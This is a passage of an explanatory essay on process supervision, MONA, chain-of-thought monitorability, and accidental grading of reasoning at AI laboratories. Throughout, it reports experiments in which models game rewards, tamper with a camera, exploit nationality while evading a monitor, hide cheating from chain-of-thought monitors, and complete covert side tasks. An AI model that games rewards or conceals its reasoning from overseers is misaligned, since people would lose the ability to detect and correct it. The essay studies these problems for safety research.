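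At NVIDIA, Moshkov and colleagues trained one of their two proof specialists by imitation, on 414,890 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. About 70% of these examples were checks of proofs or checks of those checks. They trained the other specialist by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in some attempts but not all.

For this second specialist, Moshkov and colleagues largely followed DeepSeek's reward, but they raised the weight on proof quality from 0.76 to 1 and cut the weight on honest self-assessment from 0.24 to 0. A worthless proof therefore earned nothing, even if the model assessed it honestly. Because the reward scored candour and proof quality separately, a developer could stop rewarding candour by changing the two weights, whereas Ought had counted on performance and safety coming together.

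The full system used the two specialists and the original Nemotron model to write, judge and revise proofs. It officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal cutoff. The graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

Its own verifiers had estimated a total of about 32 points. A separate jury of models, which graded the proofs after the contest, gave nearly the same total. The whole discrepancy with the official score came from the two failed problems, where the models gave about four points in total and the official graders gave two. Both panels rated these proofs as poor but gave them too much credit in the same places. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot", which more votes from similar models would not remove. Human graders corrected the score at the IMO, but in a training run the policy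 is rewarded before any person has checked the proof.

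## Evidence on readable reasoning and oversight

Laboratories' training reports contain little evidence on whether process supervision delivers its two promised safety benefits, because the laboratories chose their rewards mainly to improve results. The promised benefits are less tampering with feedback and reasoning that people can follow. In DeepMind's 2022 study, step labels barely changed trace error, and checking arithmetic is easier than detecting an AI system that intends to misbehave.

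### Approval without hindsight

The best evidence for the first benefit comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", and the method puts DeepMind's earlier argument about tampering into practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action only with

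r = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps the overseer expects to help.

In one of the team's three environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program to pass them. The tests earn up to 1 for being valid and correct, and the program earns up to 1 for the share of tests it passes. Suppose the model could write thorough or trivial tests, all correct, and its program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits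 the first step with 1 either way.

The experiment largely matched this example. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote simple tests and got a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model got a lower reward but wrote better programs.

In the second environment, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

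| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and code | Trivial tests, poor programs | Lower reward, better programs |
| Loan applications | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Blocks and a camera | The agent interfered with the camera and scored twice | The agent scored once, as intended |

The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without that information, and the change hardly affected its performance.

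Both methods used the same step rewards in the two language-model environments, so feedback on each step was not enough to prevent the problem. MONA prevented it by stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues did not restrict their step feedback in this way.

In a further test on the loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with a success estimate, obtained by having a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result. The agent's decisions again came to depend on nationality. This supports the theoretical argument that an advantage computed from outcomes restores the incentive to tamper. The researchers therefore exclude any step feedback that depends on the observed consequences of an action. Continuation labels depend on such consequences, so a PRM trained on them lacks the property that made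 MONA safer.

### What MONA costs

MONA gives up some performance by design, because an agent that optimises only the next reward will almost always collect less total reward than one that optimises the whole sum. In the programming and loan environments, the lost reward came from behaviour nobody wanted, but an agent could also miss a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably not have approved it.

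The quality of the overseer's foresight also matters. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores in the camera environment, the fully myopic agent behaved as intended less consistently. Even with large errors, they could still find a somewhat longer planning horizon at which the agent performed well without interfering with the camera.

MONA doesn't address hacks that need only one step, such as a program that memorises the expected outputs of its tests. An agent trained with it still gains by making a single action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, and suggest increasing monitoring first. They built all three environments to contain a hack, and the two with language models had only two steps. The experiments show that approval in advance can remove an incentive to tamper, but they can't measure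 how much performance a laboratory would lose by using it on a long project.

### A small tax for readable text

DeepSeek measured the loss in performance from training for readable text, a much simpler safety-related property. The language-consistency reward it used for R1 is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A 1,000-word chain with 50 words in the wrong language would earn 0.95.

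*DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics results stayed about the same and programming results fell a little. This is a small positive alignment tax, whereas Lightman and colleagues reported a negative one. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable text.

Readable text is useful to an overseer only if it includes the main reason for the model's answer. The language-consistency reward is based on a word count, so a chain of thought written entirely in English could earn the full reward while leaving that reason out.

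### Why researchers became wary of grading reasoning

Reasoning models made this second problem more important. OpenAI found that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues describe cases in which models wrote openly about exploiting a flawed reward or following a malicious instruction on a website.

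They give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans like this. The first is necessity. A transformer (the standard design for language models) can do only a limited number of calculation steps in sequence within a single token. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so some of its reasoning must appear in the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Propensity is less dependable, because training can change a habit more easily than a limit on what the model can do.

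Korbak and colleagues count process supervision among the threats to monitorability because grading the reasoning text could teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable. They also list further scaling of outcome-based training, new model designs that reason without text, and indirect pressure from rewards on the final output. They worry that showing chains of thought to users could backfire by pushing companies to make the text look safe.

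Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that penalising a model for thoughts about misbehaviour could remove those thoughts from its written reasoning while the misbehaviour continued. Baker also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues and was a senior author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

The 2025 position paper does not call for a ban on process supervision, which it notes could help people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. If process supervision greatly improved alignment and slightly reduced monitorability, a developer might reasonably use it.

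### Correct steps and bad thoughts

A PRM and a penalty for bad thoughts both score reasoning text, but they create different incentives. If a PRM marks down the false claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), the model can raise its score by writing something true. When a monitor penalizes a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan.

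When training penalizes written plans to cheat, the outcome reward often determines whether the model learns to work honestly or to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose cheating on a task always earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and writing down a plan to cheat reduces the reward by 0.5. On average, honest work earns 0.3, cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. The penalty gives the model a reason to hide its plan, but honest work still earns the least. Fixing the flaw that lets the model cheat would remove this conflict between the outcome reward and the penalty.

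Rewarding correct steps also has risks. In Cheng and colleagues' work, policies trained with a PRM learned habits that don't help a reader, such as leaving out risky steps. A PRM that penalises even errors the model later corrects would give the model a reason to leave tentative ideas out of the text. Direct evidence about this is scarce because research on monitorability has concentrated on other kinds of pressure.

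Developers can reward sound reasoning without scoring the chain of thought. In 2023, models wrote their reasoning and answer as a single solution, so a PRM that scored the solution scored everything the model wrote. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, by contrast, received only the finished proof. Scoring only the proof avoids direct pressure on the chain of thought, but some indirect pressure remains because the same model writes both the chain of thought and the proof.

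Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Vincent Cheng (2026), analyses a small training run that put direct reward pressure on the model's thoughts. The run was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while vocabulary associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

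The second run makes this fairly strong evidence that the pressure caused the change. But the evidence comes from one small run, so it can't show how much exposure a large model could tolerate.

### Graders that saw chains of thought by accident

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had graded chains of thought by mistake. Anthropic reported in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

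Reward code with access to a chain of thought doesn't necessarily use it, so the 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes with direct pressure. But in some cases the code included preference models, which score how good a response seems, and the reasoning could easily have affected those scores.

Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also generally more capable, so the increase is weak evidence that the error had this effect.

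In another, more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. If the model had been using the words as a private code, the paraphrase should have worsened its performance. The company was moderately confident that its monitoring would still work in most situations. It also put limited weight on chains of thought because it considers reading them a generally unreliable way to detect harmful intent.

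Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, pointed out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this was at least the second independent incident at Anthropic. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Chains of thought from Claude Opus 4 had also been visible to oversight, apparently because Anthropic had not made its priorities clear. Redwood thought that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error.

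The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of inputs contained a chain of thought, a random sample of 100 would include about eight of them, with about a 0.02% chance of including none. The smaller error would have been much harder to catch, since a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected input.

Redwood praised OpenAI in the same post for apparently keeping its own chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect grading of chains of thought, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made a similar mistake. It published the results in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the language models that scored training attempts had access to the chains of thought of several released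 models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Access to the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference in its monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any of the released models, yet the properties OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

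### How much the tests could rule out

Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the disclosure alone would have caused. The reviewer's remaining doubt was about rare effects. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader had marked it down each time, the model might have learned to stop mentioning the goal while keeping it, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would have changed noticeably. Such attempts would make up 15 in every million (the review's figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error).

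A tiny share of a very large training run can still be a lot of training. The reviewer estimated that the run might have included 10 trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them came from affected attempts, and seeing the chain of thought changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time, the pressure would have applied to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders was too imprecise to rule out a 1% effect.

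The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the mistake had taught the models to suppress mentions of harmful goals or other worrying facts. Even then, a monitor might notice a model carrying out a harmful action, because the model would probably need to reason about the action itself. The monitor would be more likely to miss evidence of harmful goals that the model had not yet acted on.

OpenAI's evidence is stronger than Anthropic's because OpenAI tested for effects of the error and retrained one affected model. Neither case involved a PRM or an attempt to reward correct steps. Both cases show that preventing graders from seeing the chain of thought is harder than adopting a policy to do so.

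These accidents may not be the main reason some models reveal less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of theirs than OpenAI's do, mainly because of spillover from training on outputs. The models sometimes reason in their final response, which graders are supposed to see, and may carry the habits they learn there back into the chain of thought. A new model can also pick up these habits by training on an older model's transcripts.

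### Losing monitorability without grading thoughts

If spillover matters more than accidental grading, leaving the chain of thought ungraded won't be enough to keep it informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a badly specified reward can reduce monitorability. The strongest evidence for a wider problem comes from OpenAI. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of pretraining, model design, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models.

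They measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder. The first, solving problems without a chain of thought, improved as models became better at predicting text in pretraining, and some design changes improved it further. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, these changes reduce the necessity of thinking out loud.

The second is controllability, a model's ability to change the contents of its chain of thought when asked. OpenAI has warned that a model with this ability could change its reasoning when it detects monitoring, which would make it look safer in tests than it is. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase controllability. Developers may also not notice high controllability right away. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, but the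 benchmark that showed this did not exist when Google released the model.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and a model that can control what it writes may have no reason to hide anything. They still conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Wang's co-authors include Korbak and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also co-wrote the 2025 warning.

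OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the released model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Greenblatt says that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and calls this extremely concerning. Pachocki replied that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability".

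These results weaken the case for blaming process supervision when models become harder to monitor. A laboratory that avoids PRMs and penalties could still lose much of its ability to monitor a model by making the model better at reasoning.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

If monitorability tends to decline anyway, training for it becomes more attractive. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought helps to predict its output. They do not judge whether the reasoning is correct or the intentions are good.

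For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain z_i with output o_i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))],

where x is the prompt, n is the number of chains, |o_i| is the length of the output and π gives the model's probabilities. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output has the same probability after every chain, the reward is zero. A model that wrote the same bland reasoning before honest work and before cheating would therefore earn little.

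The method caps the reward for the most informative chains so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model when the outputs that tend to follow a given chain change, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning. Bakker and Anwar (2026) emphasise that the training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to work around.

The team first trained a 120-billion-parameter model to write shorter chains of thought. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the monitorability score assigned by a language-model judge fell from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. The new reward recovered 56.3% of that loss, raising the score to about 3.66, and kept about 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered less on two sets of questions unlike those used in training (42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME). The abstract's claim that the method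 recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for these results.

A second test began with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming tasks under pressure from a monitor. Before the repair, a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating and raised false alarms on 2.9% of the other solutions. After it, the monitor still missed most of the cheating but caught 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9%. Training the model only to write reasoning chains of about the same length raised detection to just 3.9%, so the improvement came mostly from the added information rather than the added length.

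The reward also improved monitoring of models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. This is the clearest evidence that training on a chain of thought can make it more useful to an overseer, and it is a reason not to treat all such training as harmful. The reward applies to a whole chain instead of separate steps, so it isn't process supervision in the strict sense. It also doesn't require anyone to approve the reasoning.

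A chain of thought can predict a model's output without explaining it, since a model could in principle score well by drafting its answer there without giving its real reasons. The researchers found that their gains in monitorability came with more faithful reasoning, so this is less of a concern for the models they tested. But those models still benefited from writing out their reasoning. If a model can solve a problem silently, the reward might encourage it to write out its reasoning, but the model still wouldn't need to do so to solve the problem.

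## Whether the safety motive made a difference

OpenAI published its process supervision results in May 2023 and released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Several of the same people worked on both, so research proposed for safety may have helped to produce a large jump in capability. Whether it did depends on whether the safety argument came first, whether the same people brought it to the work on o1, whether the training method was still used for o1, and whether the capability work would have happened anyway.

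### From the mathematics team to o1

OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 names 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, including four of the seven people who wrote the 2023 announcement.

| Person | Earlier work | Role on o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Cobbe | 2021 verifiers, 2023 process supervision paper | Foundational contributor |
| Vineet Kosaraju | 2021 verifiers, 2023 process supervision paper | Foundational contributor |
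| Hunter Lightman | 2023 process supervision paper | Foundational contributor |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2023 process supervision paper | Foundational contributor |
| Bowen Baker | 2023 process supervision paper | Contributor, internal red teaming |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Encouraged the team to collect more step labels | Research leadership, internal red teaming |
| Jonathan Uesato | DeepMind's papers on tampering and on process feedback | Preparedness evaluations |

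The list of contributors is weaker evidence of spillover than it looks. Cobbe and Kosaraju were already scoring mathematical reasoning in 2021 to get better results, so they would probably have worked on a reasoning model even if nobody had made a safety case for step feedback. Uesato, whom Ought credited with some of the ideas behind that case, is listed under testing the finished model rather than the research that produced it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2023 and co-wrote the process supervision paper, isn't on the list, but he had left the company four months before the release.

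Lightman, who belonged to the MathGen team in 2023, described the route to o1 in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and the company had built "various different bespoke systems" to do this. A model trained with the o1 method then scored higher on mathematics tests than any of them. In its chains of thought, Lightman saw the model get stuck, write that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach. Lightman had not expected this from a model that only predicts the next token.

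Lightman didn't say which bespoke systems o1 had beaten. The 2023 combination of a fixed generator and a PRM fits the description, since the team had built it for mathematics and tested it on little else. If Lightman meant to include it, the o1 method outperformed process supervision as an alternative to it rather than extending it.

Noam Brown, who had built poker-playing AI before joining OpenAI, gave a different account of the work's origins in the same interview. Game-playing programs get much better when they have time to think, and Brown wanted the same for language models. The researchers had long discussed how to make a model notice its own mistakes. When they tried letting it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", they found that it began to backtrack and correct itself.

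A third line of work goes back to 2021. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk on the company's forum, Giambattista Parascandolo showed slides from that year. In one, GPT-3 was asked how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms per bag. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When asked to think first, it calculated the morning and afternoon weights separately and reached the correct total of 322. Parascandolo had joined OpenAI to work on reasoning and wanted one general-purpose reasoner that would not need separate training in every subject.

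Prompts like this were unreliable, and Parascandolo said that good examples of thinking were hard to find because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Lightman had complained of a similar shortage in 2023, saying that the internet contains few solutions to hard mathematics problems. The two researchers described different remedies. OpenAI paid people that year to judge steps that a model had written. For o1, according to Parascandolo, it used reinforcement learning so that the model would develop its own way of reasoning.

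### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1's training

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that it trained o1 with a PRM. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, but does not specify what the algorithm rewarded. The *o1 system card* (2024) describes the training in similarly general terms.

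The announcement does mention a "learned scoring function" for choosing among finished solutions. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems with one attempt at each, 12.5 with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 13.9 when the scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A version of o1 used a similar function, together with tests, to choose which programs to submit under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random submissions.

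This is recognisably best-of-N selection, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used their reward models. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the function scored steps or whole solutions, so it could be a PRM or an ORM. Using a reward model to pick solutions is also weak evidence that the company used one in training.

OpenAI's researchers had at least one chance to clarify the matter, when someone asked after the forum talk whether o1 was good only at mathematics because its reward model had focused on it. The speakers replied that o1 was good at other subjects too, but didn't mention a reward model.

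Press reports in November 2023 about an OpenAI project called Q* fuelled much of the speculation. Q* could supposedly solve some mathematics problems, and some outsiders guessed that it combined a PRM with search. The reports relied on unnamed sources and can't establish how OpenAI trained o1, which it released ten months later. In the podcast, the interviewer mentioned Q* while joking about o1's code name, Strawberry, and Brown moved on to another subject.

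A forum post from September 2024, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, calls o1 the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step of a chain of thought improves both capability and alignment. As a reader pointed out in reply, OpenAI's public documents neither confirm nor deny the use of process supervision. The post also cites a roughly fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for o1-preview. OpenAI instead attributed its safety results to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them.

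### A reversal in the safety argument

In 2023, OpenAI argued that process supervision was safer because it trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. Sixteen months later, when it announced o1, OpenAI argued for leaving the chain of thought alone. It wrote that monitors can look for signs of manipulation only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought".

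A developer can't fully follow both safety arguments. The year before Korbak and colleagues published their warning about the risk of grading a model's thoughts, OpenAI had based a product decision partly on that risk.

OpenAI could have used a PRM without breaking the new rule, because scoring steps for mathematical correctness need not involve policy compliance or user preferences. The rule seems to conflict with the same announcement's statement that OpenAI had integrated its behaviour policies into the chain of thought. Perhaps the company showed the model how to reason about the policies and then rewarded only its final responses, which would reconcile the two passages, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in the announcement.

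### The 2025 Olympiad model

By the time an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, even the overlap with the 2023 paper's team had shrunk. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* is an interview with the core team of Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Brown. None of the three had co-written the 2023 paper, though Wei and Brown had worked on o1. They did the final work in about two months, building on the work of many colleagues.

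Wei said that reinforcement learning had previously focused on verifiable rewards, and that the early encouraging sign for the new technique was progress on tasks that are hard to verify. Ought had expected people to need process supervision for such tasks. But the team's stated aim was general capability. Hsu told Scientific American that OpenAI's goal was to build AGI and that everything in the project had to be useful for that goal.

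The model's proofs were correct but unpleasant to read. Wei called their style "a little atrocious" and said the small team knew how to optimise for readability but hadn't done so as hard. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof and had to agree on whether it was correct. The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs before publication but posted the originals for transparency. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had named human understanding as their main aim, but this team could leave readability for later even though people had to check every proof.

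One result does match an early hope for process supervision, though a single problem is weak evidence. On the sixth problem, the hardest that year, the model used a great deal of computation and then responded that it had no answer. Brown recalled mathematicians complaining that earlier reasoning models gave convincing but wrong solutions to such problems. In 2023, OpenAI had called reducing logical mistakes a critical step towards aligned AGI, so a model that reports when it has no answer is progress of the kind it wanted.

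### Which came first

Whether the safety motive made a difference depends on how much of the later work counts as process supervision. In 2021, researchers were already scoring partial solutions and prompting models to reason step by step to get better answers. Ought published its safety argument in April 2022, before the first published experiments with human step labels, and DeepMind's work on approving single actions dates from 2020.

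The safety argument also led to its own line of research. One of the MONA researchers recalled getting the idea from Paul Christiano or his blog posts, and also from Uesato, and said the other authors had got it from the two of them. The MONA paper was partly meant to separate the source of the safety benefit from other methods called process supervision. So the idea that Christiano, Ought and Uesato had discussed continued in a small research programme at DeepMind, whose researchers don't recommend it for current systems. This programme was separate from the much larger effort to train reasoning models.

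### What would have happened anyway

The best evidence that the safety motive sped up capability research is PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released their 800,000 step labels partly to encourage alignment research. Other teams then used the labels to train PRMs, often just to get more correct answers, and Cheng and colleagues' best results depended on them. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. A company thinking only about competition might well have kept the step labels private too.

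If so, the safety motive contributed to open research on PRMs. Without the dataset, these teams would have had to rely on automatic labels. Math-Shepherd had made such labels available by the end of 2023, but models trained on them were much worse at finding errors. However, most of the gains from this research were on small models, and most laboratories that describe their rewards for large models don't score individual steps.

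The case that the safety motive contributed to o1 itself is weak. Brown said that OpenAI's leadership was convinced that something in this direction had to work and kept investing through early failures. On Brown's first day, Sam Altman laid out the company's priorities, and Brown came away certain that AGI was the real one. With that aim and several groups of researchers already working on reasoning, OpenAI didn't need a safety argument to continue the work.

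DeepSeek-R1's success with outcome rewards supports the same conclusion. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that attempts to replicate R1 make it fairly clear that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". But R1 came out after o1, when researchers already knew that long chains of thought were worth pursuing. Its success shows that a laboratory can train such a model without a PRM, though it leaves open whether OpenAI learned anything useful from PRMs while developing o1.

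Experience with step labels may have taught the team how to grade mathematical work or which kinds of reward a model would exploit. It may equally have slowed the team down. One o1 researcher, when asked about experiments that hadn't worked, said there were probably hundreds, too many to list. If training on step rewards was one of them, the safety motive could have delayed o1 slightly. On the available evidence, a model like o1 would probably have appeared at about the same time without the safety motive.

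### Whether a negative tax helps safety

People who accept that process supervision improved performance still disagree about whether that is a good thing. OpenAI hoped in 2023 that a negative alignment tax would increase adoption. In 2022, Ought thought it was urgent to push for process-based training, because it was still undecided which kind of system would dominate and outcome-based systems in particular might become locked in.

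*The case for a negative alignment tax* gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the enormous commercial pressure to build more capable AI, which it treats as nearly inescapable. That pressure works against safety methods that reduce performance and favors those that improve it. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. The paper argues that every leading laboratory uses RLHF for reasons other than concern about catastrophe. It also includes a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. The survey is useful evidence of opinion in the field, but the majority could be wrong.

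In the comments, the authors distinguish methods that developers can use for either safety or capability from methods that inherently improve both. Only the second kind, in which they include RLHF, supports their argument, because developers can use the first kind to improve capability without improving safety. One reader doubted that RLHF belongs in the second group, suggesting that raters could reward responses for being helpful but not for being harmless, without making the model less capable.

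Math-Shepherd kept the step scores of process supervision but dropped the human approval that was supposed to make it safer. Step scores did have a negative alignment tax in mathematics, meaning that they improved performance instead of reducing it, but this gave developers no reason to keep the human approval.

Another reader pointed out that "alignment tax" has several meanings. Safety work might make AI more useful on average, a negative tax in one sense, even if the first transformative AI that someone could build safely is still harder to build than the first dangerous one. A PRM that adds a few points on competition problems could have a negative tax in the first sense without changing that difference in difficulty.

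Critics of such work argue that it can do harm even when it helps alignment more than capabilities. For example, one essential line of alignment research might take 25 years because each result depends on the one before, so hiring more people wouldn't shorten it. A method that brings dangerous AI forward by a year would leave a year less for that research. If the method shortened the research by only a few months, it would do more harm than good, however useful its contribution to alignment was in itself.

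This argument is about alignment research in general. Applying it to process supervision requires an estimate of how much the method accelerated AI, and nobody seems to have published one. If o1 would have arrived at about the same time anyway, the harm was small, but so was the influence that advocates of a negative tax were counting on. *The case for a negative alignment tax* warns against "safetywashing", or passing off capability gains as safety progress. Lightman and colleagues were open about what they had measured, so calling their experiments safetywashing would be unfair. The criticism applies more to the phrase "negative alignment tax", which implies a safety gain that they hadn't tested.

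### Whether it was a safety method at all

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes writes that calling the method process-based is "almost a shell game", because the auditors in the lidar example never see the AI's private thinking.

Byrnes was discussing Karnofsky's proposal, in which an AI might think for five hours before proposing an email, not OpenAI's paper. The objection is weaker against the paper, because a single line of algebra leaves little room for hidden planning. Byrnes was open to the argument that a language model can't think enough between one token and the next to form a plan. The objection is more serious for a model that writes a long chain of thought and is graded only on its answer, or for one that can solve hard problems without writing anything down.

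The safety benefit that Byrnes does accept in Karnofsky's version depends on the same two conditions as MONA: actions are approved before they are taken, and they get no credit from later rewards. An AI trained this way would still learn to impress its auditors, but Byrnes tentatively agrees with Karnofsky that this sort of habit doesn't lead to a catastrophe. The ordinary definition of process supervision includes neither condition. On this view, researchers who dropped human approval from PRMs gave up less safety than OpenAI's announcement suggests, because feedback on steps had never provided much.

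The conditions also limit what the AI can achieve. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing a laser sensor asks to spend $225 on an official safety standard, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, so training favours requests that look useful to the auditor over requests that resolve the AI's actual confusion. Outcome feedback would avoid this by rewarding the purchase if the design improved. Byrnes suspects that for very advanced AI the alignment tax could be "potentially infinite", meaning that the system would achieve nothing of significance, but cautions that this prediction assumes an AI closer to a human brain than to a language model.
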